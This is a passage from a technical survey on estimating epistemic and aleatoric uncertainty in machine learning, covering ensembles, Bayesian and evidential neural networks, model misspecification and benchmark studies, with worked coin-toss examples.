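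In the experiments, epistemic uncertainty made up a larger share of total uncertainty as the ensemble grew. Christensen and colleagues reduced this bias with a jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each member left out in turn to measure how much it depends on ensemble size. After this correction, average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed with extra members once there were at least as many members as classes. Larger ensembles were also better at detecting the unfamiliar classes, but not clearly better at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

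Adding members trained by the same procedure cannot make an ensemble represent theories that the procedure never produces. In the coin example with seven heads in ten tosses, a thousand members would all predict 0.7, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would still be zero.

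## Do Bayesian and evidential neural networks measure it?

An ensemble of one-parameter models shows no epistemic uncertainty about a coin's bias after seven heads in ten tosses. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the bias gets a posterior mean of 0.667 and a posterior variance of 0.017 from the same tosses. A Bayesian neural network applies the same reasoning to its weights w, starting from a prior P(w) and treating each setting of the weights as a hypothesis. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on the approximation. It would depend on the prior and the model even if the posterior were exact.

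### Weights are not theories

Different weights can produce the same function. In a tiny network whose output is w₂ × w₁ × x, weights of 2 and 3 give a slope of 6, and so do 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. In a layer of 50 hidden units, reordering the units leaves the function unchanged, and there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders. A posterior can therefore be spread widely over weights that all give the same answer.

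Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues saw this difference when they compared long sampling runs on CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). About 91% of the predicted probabilities varied hardly more between runs than within each run, but some of the weights differed greatly from run to run.

A prior over weights that looks reasonable can also imply a prior over functions that few people would choose. If w₁ and w₂ each have a standard normal prior, the slope of the tiny network has a 22% chance of lying between −0.1 and 0.1, compared with 8% if the slope itself had that prior. Depth makes this worse. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate that standard normal weights in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units give its output a standard deviation of about 1,000, for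 data on a scale of about 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew image classifiers from such a prior and found that a typical one assigned nearly all photographs to the same few classes.

### Four ways to approximate the posterior

**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with the member of a simpler family of distributions that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes this as turning a sampling problem into an optimization problem. The usual "mean-field" family gives every weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Assuming independence can distort the uncertainty estimates. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, but their difference only with a standard deviation of 1.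 The best mean-field approximation gives both a standard deviation of 0.14, which slightly overstates the uncertainty about the sum and understates the uncertainty about the difference by a factor of seven.

**Monte Carlo dropout** estimates epistemic uncertainty with a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and this method keeps doing so during prediction. Each random pattern gives a different prediction, and the spread of these predictions is the uncertainty estimate. Researchers have interpreted the method as variational inference with an unusual family of distributions, in which each unit is either on or off. The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the user chooses. Foong and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer that, in linear models with a fixed dropout rate and regularizer, the spread does not shrink as the dataset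 grows.

**The Laplace approximation** starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how sharply the log posterior curves at the trained weights. Sharper curvature means a smaller variance. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the curvature at the peak is 47.6, which gives a variance of 1/47.6 = 0.021, fairly close to the exact 0.017. For a network with a million weights, the matrix of curvatures has 10¹² entries, so people usually keep only part of it. The approximation also describes only one peak of the posterior.

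**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (HMC) draws samples that, given enough time, follow the exact posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, accepts or rejects the place where it ends up, and repeats. This takes an enormous amount of computation. For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues took 70,248 steps per sample on a machine with 512 specialized chips, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They meant it for studying the posterior, not as a practical method.

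### Overconfidence between clusters of data

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported that mean-field variational inference can make predictions that are far too confident in the gap between two clusters of observations. To explain this, Foong and colleagues later trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on two clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, as did exact inference for an infinitely wide network. But predictions from mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout were as confident in the gap as they were at the data.

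The explanation is geometric. Once the first layer is fixed, the variance of the output is a constant plus a sum over the hidden units:

variance of the unit's output weight × (unit's activation)²

A unit's activation is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is convex. A sum of convex functions cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlations between the output weights could cancel some of the variance near the data and leave a hump in the gap, but neither approximation includes them. Foong and colleagues proved that, for dropout that keeps all the inputs, the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. For mean-field inference, they proved that it never exceeds the sum of those two variances along certain lines. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can be at most 0.14 between them on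 such a line, however wide the gap.

The approximate inference causes the failure here, because HMC used the same network and prior and did show the uncertainty. With two or more hidden layers, both approximations can in principle produce any pattern of variance, but training did not find the right one, and the deeper networks were often overconfident in the gap by a factor of ten. When Foong and colleagues started a network from a good solution, further training removed the uncertainty, so the training objective is part of the problem. Farquhar, Smith and Gal are more optimistic about depth in *Liberty or Depth* (2020), where they show mean-field networks regaining uncertainty between clusters as layers are added. They regard deep mean-field networks as potentially very expressive.

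Foong and colleagues also tested how the missing uncertainty affects active learning. Each method started with five random examples from a dataset about ships' engines and chose 50 more, each time taking the one with the highest predictive variance. The table shows each method's error on test data. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen by variance | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: chosen by variance | Four hidden layers: random |
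|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the approximate methods did far worse than choosing points at random. Mean-field inference kept choosing points on the outside of the data and never sampled the clusters nearest the middle. Adding layers closed most of the gap with random choice, but the approximate methods still showed almost none of the improvement over it that exact inference did.

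A later remedy is to approximate the distribution over functions instead of over weights. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) repeated the two-cluster test with such a method, which recovered the uncertainty between the clusters.

### Better predictions from a sharpened posterior

Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that following Bayes' rule could make predictions worse. They sampled weights with a cheaper relative of HMC and varied a temperature T:

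posterior at temperature T ∝ (P(D | w) × P(w))^(1/T)

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of T = 1. A "cold" posterior with T = 0.1 counts every observation ten times, so seven heads in ten tosses count as 70 in 100, and the variance falls from 0.017 to 0.002. On CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, the posterior at T = 1 predicted less well than a single ordinary network. Temperatures below 0.1 did much better on CIFAR-10, and temperatures from about 0.01 to 0.2 were best for the reviews.

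Wenzel and colleagues largely ruled out inaccurate inference as the cause, because their sampler agreed with HMC on small problems. They suspected the prior, although changing its variance did not remove the effect. A year later, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on both tasks and found that T = 1 beat both a single network and a deep ensemble. They traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. The copies add evidence that the likelihood does not count, and a lower temperature partly makes up for this. On that account, the problem is the model's likelihood, which no longer describes the data.

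The results on film reviews are less settled, because neither team augmented that data. The teams did use different samplers and priors (with variances of 1 and 1/40), and either difference could matter. In any case, tuning the temperature for accuracy also changes the amount of doubt, by a factor of about eight in the coin example.

### Near-exact posteriors and corrupted inputs

Izmailov and colleagues also found that, across 16 kinds of image corruption, HMC was the worst of the five methods they tried. The sampled networks were over five percentage points more accurate than a single conventional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but were right only 44% of the time on heavily pixelated ones, compared with 69% for the single network.

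*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains this with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value 0, so its weight never affects the prediction during training, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. HMC therefore draws these weights at random from the prior. If noise at test time gives 100 such pixels a value of 0.5, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures), the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 to a hidden unit's input. Ordinary training avoids the problem because its regularizer pushes unused weights to zero. Deep ensembles avoid it too, because they average networks trained this way.

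The same thing happens whenever the training inputs never vary in some direction. The problem comes from the prior, which treats the corner pixels as no less important than the rest, and not from the inference. Izmailov and colleagues replaced this prior with one that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. The Bayesian networks then became competitive with deep ensembles, though they still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast.

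This remedy makes doubt harder to measure. If the weights on the corner pixels are close to zero under every plausible theory, those pixels have almost no effect on any theory's prediction, so unusual values there won't make the theories disagree.

### Doubt that need not rise far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that there is a general trade-off of this kind. They question the common assumption that a Bayesian neural network must be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Their simplest counterexample has only two theories, which make different predictions for every input. Once data from a small region show which theory is right, no doubt remains about any input, however far it lies from that region.

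For neural networks, they used the fact that a very wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions in which a kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the values at two inputs go together. After one observation at x₀ with noise variance σ², the variance due to doubt at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₀)² / (k(x₀, x₀) + σ²)

Suppose the only observation is at x₀ = 4 and σ² = 0.1. The kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which depends only on distance, gives a variance of 0.09 at x = 4 and 1.00 at x = 1, so uncertainty rises away from the data. The kernel x × x′, which describes straight lines through the origin, gives 0.10 at x = 4 and 0.006 at x = 1, so uncertainty falls as x moves from the observation towards zero.

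D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernels of common network architectures produce epistemic uncertainty that does not reflect where the training data lie. Inference was exact in these tests, and HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results, so the cause is the prior over functions, which the architecture largely determines. Some architectures, such as those with cosine activations, have a kernel similar to the distance-based one. But a prior that generalizes well often does so by assuming that patterns continue beyond the data, and this assumption keeps uncertainty low there.

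Whether this is a failure depends on how people use the uncertainty. Someone who really believes that the line passes through zero should be sure of its height near zero. The mistake is to use uncertainty about the answer to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it doesn't measure unfamiliarity. It can still work fairly well in practice. The averaged prediction of Izmailov and colleagues' HMC networks was less confident on a house number than on a familiar photograph 88% of the time. A deep ensemble ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time, and a specialized detector did so 99% of the time.

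### What recent work can say in defence

The most modest defence of these networks is that a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty is better than none. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* argues this for Monte Carlo dropout, while acknowledging that it only approximates Bayesian inference. Toure and Stephens (2026) provide stronger support. When they trained an entire Bayesian network, label noise hardly changed its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

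Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation that the Laplace approximation needs so that it can be used on very large models. If g is the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights, and Σ is the covariance of the weights, the epistemic variance is approximately gᵀΣg. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, replace Σ with the identity matrix, so the estimate becomes the squared length of the gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass through an existing network. They argue that when the real training data are unavailable, estimating Σ from substitute data can be worse than ignoring it. In a test on newsgroup posts, the rank correlation with an estimate from the full data was 0.979 for the identity matrix and 0.920 to 0.962 for covariances estimated from posts on a single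 topic.

On small artificial problems, their estimate had a rank correlation with sampled posteriors of 0.91 to 0.97 with several classes, but 0.44 to 0.99 with two. It can only rank inputs, because the true scale of Σ is missing. For a coin model whose single weight is the log-odds of heads, the gradient is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the estimate is 0.25² = 0.0625 whether the coin has been tossed ten times or ten million times.

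### When features hide the difference

Some methods that need less computation are Bayesian only in the last layer, or measure how far an input's features (the numbers that the earlier layers compute from it) lie from those of the training data. Both approaches fail if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. For example, a network might learn to tell cats from dogs by the shape of their ears, and then compute the same features for a fox as for a cat. Any given setting of the last layer's weights then produces the same prediction for both animals, so better inference over that layer cannot fix this fault in the model.

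Spectral normalization is one defence. It rescales each layer's weight matrix so that the matrix cannot stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a chosen factor c. This alone does not prevent collapse, since a layer that always outputs zero obeys the limit. The protection comes from combining it with residual layers, which add their result to their input and so compute x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most c, and c is below 1, then

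(1 − c) × old distance ≤ new distance ≤ (1 + c) × old distance

Two different inputs can no longer end up with identical features, but the guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The guarantee also does not cover layers that reduce the number of features. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to difference in meaning, since an image of a fox may be closer in pixels to some images of cats than those images are to each other.

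### Why labels cannot teach a network its own doubt

An evidential network has fixed weights instead of a posterior over weights. It outputs a distribution over the class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, or a beta distribution when there are two classes. For a coin, a uniform prior becomes Beta(8, 4) after seven heads and three tails. Beta(800, 400) has the same mean but represents much less uncertainty about the probability of heads. The approach is attractive because one pass through the network gives both the prediction and this uncertainty.

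The difficulty is that the training data contain only outcomes, not probabilities. Let Q be the distribution that the network outputs for the chance p of heads. Its predicted probability of heads is the average of p under Q. If the loss depends only on that average, Beta(8, 4), Beta(800, 400) and complete certainty that p = 2/3 all give the same loss, however many tosses there are.

Other losses average the log loss over Q. This is worse because it rewards the network for reporting no epistemic uncertainty, even if it has seen hardly any data. For a fair coin, certainty that p = 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit, compared with 1.443 bits for a uniform distribution over p and 1.737 bits for an even split between 0.9 and 0.1.

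Designers therefore add a regularizer, a penalty that pulls Q towards a uniform distribution. In a simple version, the loss for each toss is

average of −ln P(toss) under Q + λ × KL(Q, uniform)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If 70% of the tosses land heads, the average loss is lowest at Q = Beta(1 + 0.7/λ, 1 + 0.3/λ). The number of tosses does not appear in this formula, so the reported doubt depends on λ and not on the amount of data:

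| Tosses, 70% heads | Variance of p, exact posterior | Variance of p, λ = 0.1 | Variance of p, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.0171 | 0.0021 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000021 | 0.0171 | 0.0021 |

With λ = 0.1, the network's doubt happens to be right after ten tosses and is about 8,000 times too large after 100,000.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses proposed for such networks give them no incentive to represent their epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the result and concluded that there seems to be no loss that does for doubt what ordinary scoring rules do for probabilities. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in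 *Position*, draw on this work and on a 2024 analysis led by Jürgens. They conclude that the regularizer tightly controls evidential estimates, which are meaningful only relative to one another. (Johnson and colleagues' training on pairs of answers gets around the problem by using different data.)

The estimates can be weak even as relative scores. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) compared methods on four text datasets. On restaurant reviews, estimated uncertainty correlated with actual errors at 0.142 for an evidential network, 0.185 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.201 for a deep ensemble. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other datasets.

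### Separate outputs for noise and doubt

Their own design, CREDENCE, estimates noise and doubt with different parts of a network. It is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a review praises the food, and then predicts the final label from those concepts. Five small predictors share one language model with fixed weights, and the variance between their predictions is the estimate of doubt. A separate output estimates noise and is trained to predict how much the people who annotated the text disagreed.

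On the restaurant reviews, annotators had marked 52% of the concept labels "unknown". The noise estimate had a correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who did so, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. Most of this gain came from the annotators' labels, as the results for other training targets show:

| Training target for the noise output | Correlation of noise with annotators' "unknown" rate | Correlation of doubt with mistakes |
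|---|---|---|
| Annotator disagreement | 0.785 | 0.287 |
| Noise inferred from prediction errors | 0.523 | 0.279 |
| Entropy of the predictions | 0.412 | 0.281 |
| None | 0.356 | 0.285 |

The doubt estimate hardly changed, so it had the independence the designers wanted. But without a training target for noise, the design estimated noise no better than the best existing method. Labels from several annotators are expensive, and most measurements of the physical world have no equivalent. Even with such labels, the noise estimate's correlation with annotators' disagreement was at most 0.198 on a set of online comments labelled using 28 emotion categories.

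Among the reviews with low doubt, the system was right more often when noise was high (86%) than when it was low (79%). Annotators' disagreement about the concepts is evidently not the same as uncertainty about the final label. The researchers also replaced some of the predicted concepts with the annotators' answers. Correcting the noisiest concepts, whose uncertainty the system had classed as irreducible, raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while correcting the most doubtful ones raised it by 6.4.

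*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) also trains the doubt output, to estimate the size of the error in each predicted concept. The two outputs have separate weights and take different parts of the language model's features as input, so training one never changes the other. On five datasets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods such as ensembles and dropout, and accuracy was no lower.

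Part of that result comes from a penalty that pushes the correlation towards zero. Without the penalty, the correlation on the restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23, which is still low. A low correlation is not a merit in itself, as de Jong and colleagues pointed out. It is more informative to test whether the scores are useful. On a set of questions with known ambiguity, Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received a higher doubt score than a right one. From the least to the most ambiguous questions, the rate fell from 76% to 65% for their design. For a deep ensemble, it fell from 73% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

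However, the target for doubt is flawed because it includes noise. It is the absolute gap between the predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1. If a network correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, this gap is 0.5 on every toss. The gap is also 0.5 on the first toss of the factory coin, so an output trained on such gaps would assign both coins the same doubt. Lahlou and colleagues' DEUP avoids this by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted error.

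## What happens when no theory under consideration is true

Ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much the learner's existing theories disagree. If none of those theories is true, which statisticians call misspecification, they can come to agree while their predictions stay wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the model in a Bayesian analysis almost never matches exactly how the data arose. More data generally do not correct a wrong set of theories, though they do reduce the influence of a poor prior.

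### Certain and wrong

Suppose a learner judges a fair coin by two theories with equal prior weight. Theory A gives heads a probability of 0.6, and theory B gives it 0.2. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. Since about half the tosses land heads, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

½ ln 3 + ½ ln ½ ≈ 0.203 nats per toss

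After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million to one.

| Tosses, half of them heads | Odds of A over B | Predicted probability of heads | Doubt (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 0.509 | 0.086 |
| 20 | 58 | 0.593 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 640 million | 0.600 | under a billionth |

The learner ends up almost certain of one theory, although both are false. Its best prediction comes after six tosses, when it is still unsure and the errors of the two theories nearly cancel. Bayes' rule moves weight towards the better single theory even when a blend of the two would predict better.

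The evidence favours theory A by 0.203 nats per toss because the fair coin is 0.223 nats from theory B and 0.020 from theory A, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The posterior therefore settles on whichever theory is nearest to the truth, however far away that is. Berk proved a version of this result in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended it to models with infinitely many parameters. The same thing happens with curves. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fits a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 points from a sine wave. The band of uncertainty around the line narrows each time, even though the line is still wrong.

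If two theories are equally far from the truth, chance determines which one the learner favors. For example, if a coin is fair but the learner's only theories are that the probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4, the chance that it assigns at least 99% probability to one of them is 27% after 100 tosses and 91% after 10,000. This may be one reason why Bayesian analyses of large genetic datasets produce spuriously high probabilities for particular evolutionary trees.

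The posterior may not even converge to the nearest theory. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a case in which the nearest theory has substantial prior weight but the posterior never settles on it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression when the model assumed equal noise everywhere but the data had uneven noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more terms. This happens because an average of bad theories can be much closer to the truth than any theory in it, similar to the six-toss row in the table.

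A misspecified learner can also estimate the quantity of interest without bias but miscalculate the estimate's precision. Suppose it estimates a mean from 100 measurements and assumes a noise variance of 1, when the real variance is 4. It calculates a standard deviation of 0.1 for its estimate, when the correct value is 0.2, so its 95% intervals will contain the true mean only about 67% of the time.

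This matters for safety proposals that assume the collection contains the true theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive upper bounds on the probability of harm that hold only if the true theory has a prior above zero. If the true theory is missing, they note, belief moves to the nearest theories. Suppose tails is the harmful outcome for the fair coin. The true risk is 50%, but theory A puts it at 40%, and the only theory that overestimates the risk has lost almost all its weight.

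### Bias that passes for noise

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the standard measures of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias, the systematic part of a predictor's error. Worse, the estimate of noise ends up including that bias.

Suppose the temperature under certain conditions averages 20 degrees with a noise variance of 1, and all five members of an ensemble forecast 18. Each network learns its variance output from its own squared errors, which average 1 + 2² = 5. The ensemble therefore estimates an aleatoric variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of 0, although noise accounts for only 1 of the 5. The other 4 come from the members' shared 2-degree error, which a better model would avoid.

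Some bias is approximation error, like that of the drug model restricted to straight lines. Large neural networks can represent almost any function, so Jiménez and colleagues worry more about estimation bias, which arises when limited data and regularization keep training from reaching the right function even though the model can represent it. They demonstrated this with a curve that wiggles fast with almost no noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. A deep ensemble smoothed over the wiggles. On the left, where its predictions were worst, it overestimated the noise and reported little epistemic uncertainty.

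They also trained networks on 20 separate datasets and, like Jain and Bates, found that an ordinary ensemble leaves out the variation that comes from the data.

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a learner cannot fully represent its epistemic uncertainty, because it cannot compare itself with the truth. This is right for a learner that looks only at the spread of its own theories, but held-out data can expose bias on familiar kinds of input, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend using such data to do so. They also advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This advice suits ensembles but not evidential networks, whose regularizers can make the estimates far too large.

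### Posterior risk

To judge how wrong an uncertainty estimate is, someone needs the correct value to compare it with. Wizgall and colleagues propose posterior risk for this purpose. It is the expected loss of the prediction that a system actually makes, averaged over all the truths that remain plausible given the data. A reference posterior, which has the correct prior and the correct likelihood, supplies the plausible truths and their weights. With squared error,

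posterior risk = noise + variance of the plausible truths + (prediction − their average)²

The last term is the deployment gap, and the last two terms together make up the epistemic part. The formula separates how much uncertainty the data leave from how badly the system uses the data, which people often confuse.

The learner in the earlier example is certain of 0.6 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. If the coin came from a factory that makes every bias equally often, a uniform prior is correct, and the reference posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0024.

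| Part | Correct value | Learner's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2476 | 0.24 |
| Variance of the plausible truths | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Deployment gap | 0.0100 | None |
| Total | 0.2600 | 0.24 |

About four-fifths of the epistemic part is the gap. A perfect estimate of the spread would have missed most of the problem.

Posterior risk also differs from excess risk, which DEUP is designed to predict. Excess risk compares a prediction with the truth, so a learner that has never tossed a coin and guesses 0.5 has no excess risk if the coin happens to be fair. Wizgall and colleagues find this unintuitive, since the learner could not have known that its guess was right. In the factory example, the epistemic part of this learner's posterior risk is 1/12, or about 0.083.

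Nobody has a reference posterior for a real problem, so Wizgall and colleagues offer posterior risk as a standard for testing estimators, not as an estimator itself.

### Seventeen methods against a known answer

Their benchmark combines the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets with artificial outcomes generated from priors they chose. They used three families of functions (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks), four noise patterns and two ways of covering the inputs with training data. That makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. Because they knew the prior, they could compute the reference posterior and rank every test input by its correct uncertainty. They then measured how well each method's ranking agreed with this reference ranking.

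The rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was therefore easier to rank, and even the best method ranked epistemic uncertainty only moderately well. The best two of the 17 methods were VLGP, which uses one Gaussian process for the outcome and another for the noise, and SNGP-Het, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a spectrally normalized network. DEUP and an evidential network came last.

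For every method, the epistemic estimates agreed better with the variance of the plausible truths than with the full epistemic part of posterior risk. They agreed only weakly with the prediction's distance from the generated truth. Jiménez and colleagues' argument implies this pattern, since a shared bias doesn't show up in the spread.

DEUP's poor result is excusable because the benchmark has no repeated measurements at the same input. The researchers therefore had to give DEUP a single noise level for the whole dataset, although the noise varied in three of the four patterns. DEUP's designers had warned about this situation. The evidential network has a deeper problem, because its epistemic estimate is its noise estimate divided by another of its outputs, and the likelihood of the outcomes does not determine how to split the total uncertainty between noise and epistemic uncertainty.

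The rankings were fairly stable across datasets and priors. Methods did better when the truth was generated from a prior like their own, especially the tree methods, which gained about four places. But the same methods ranked at the top and bottom under all three priors.

The benchmark also tested spectral normalization, the defence against feature collapse. It raised the correlation between estimated epistemic uncertainty and posterior risk by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate this uncertainty from a single network's features, and made no difference to deep ensembles or dropout. Stronger ordinary regularization achieved at most half that gain.

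These results cover only regression on tabular data, mostly with small models. They are also measured by rank correlation, so a method could do well even if its uncertainty estimates were a hundred times too small.

### How entangled should the two estimates be?

In the new benchmark, the correct values of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which are the noise and the variance of the plausible truths, had an average correlation of 0.42. Some correlation is natural because noisier observations provide less information about the underlying function. The high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between aleatoric and epistemic estimates may therefore not be due entirely to a failure to separate the two.

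| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Excess over the truth, epistemic = variance | Excess over the truth, epistemic = posterior risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Most of these methods try to estimate the variance. Judged against it, several are hardly entangled, and the deep ensemble's estimates are slightly less correlated than they should be. The complaint about entanglement is stronger if epistemic uncertainty includes the deployment gap, because that gap is less related to noise and the correct correlation is therefore lower.

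Human labels for CIFAR-10 test images support the same conclusion for photographs. Using these labels, Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true noise and the regret. The networks made most of their avoidable errors on images that people found ambiguous. The high correlations that earlier researchers reported on CIFAR-10 may therefore be largely correct. Neither result rules out a fault in the methods on ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that much of the correlation was avoidable. In the new benchmark, the least entangled methods were not the most accurate.

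### Can red wine test a model of white wine?

Without a reference posterior, researchers often test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by checking whether they rise on out-of-distribution inputs. Wizgall and colleagues examined this practice by training each method on eleven chemical measurements of white wines, then testing it on other white wines and some red ones. They scored each method by how often it gave a red wine a higher epistemic estimate than a white one.

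| Score used | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 98% | 54% |
| VLGP | 98% | 53% |
| SNGP-Het | 98% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 97% | 67% |
| Evidential network | 48% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on both colours | Over 99% | 95% |

Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, so when the test includes all the wines, a plain measure of distance does as well as the best methods. On this full set, the test's ranking of the methods had a correlation of about 0.78 with their ranking in the main benchmark. The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, about 134 of each on average. The correlation fell to about 0.28, and to roughly zero when they defined epistemic uncertainty as the variance.

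The matched red wines still had unusual combinations of features, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. In the runs where the exact answer was available, their correct variance was 1.36 times that of the matched white wines, so the estimates should have been higher for the reds. The deep ensemble's estimate was higher by a factor of 1.49, while VLGP's was higher by a factor of only 1.05 and SNGP-Het's was lower. But with distance held constant, VLGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the correct variance, against 0.37 for the ensemble's. Anyone choosing a method by the matched test would have picked the ensemble, which was worse than VLGP at ranking wines in general.

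Even a perfect estimate of the variance would have picked out the matched red wines only 64% of the time, because a wine can be recognizably red without its quality being much harder to predict. This is a strong reason not to use detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty. It is also consistent with Paplhám and colleagues' proof that the two tasks have different ideal scores. On CIFAR-10, they found almost no correlation (0.04) between how methods ranked on regret and how they ranked on detecting very different images.

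The wine result comes from one shift in one dataset, and the split between near and far inputs may not generalize. In Paplhám and colleagues' photographs, the same methods did well at detecting both near and far inputs. Detection is also useful in itself, and separating the two uncertainties helps with it. Adding the noise estimate to one network's epistemic estimate lowered its detection score on the full set of wines from 95% to 62%.

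### Making room for a missing theory

The obvious fix is to consider more theories. *Marginal Likelihoods in Phylogenetics* works through the case of 50 heads in 100 tosses with priors that cover every possible bias. With a uniform prior, the posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.049, so the learner is neither wrong nor overconfident. The Scientist AI design takes the same idea much further, using a prior that favours short theories but excludes none.

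Considering a larger set of theories helps only if the set includes what was missing. A learner that considers every possible probability of heads will still be wrong about a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, the error was assuming the same amount of noise everywhere, and adding terms for the curve gave the learner more ways to go wrong. Jewson adds that nobody can rule out misspecification even in some very complex models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest bounds based on partial theories, which would not have to describe the whole world correctly, but they list this as an open problem.

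Another idea is to reserve some prior weight for "none of these". Bayes' rule can't update that hypothesis until someone specifies what data it predicts. For a coin, a reasonable stand-in is to treat every bias as equally likely. If this hypothesis starts at 1%, theories A and B split the rest, and half the tosses land heads, its probability is about 2% after 100 tosses, 97% after 500 and above 99.999% after 1,000. The size of the reserve matters little, since cutting it to 0.01% delays the change by fewer than 250 tosses.

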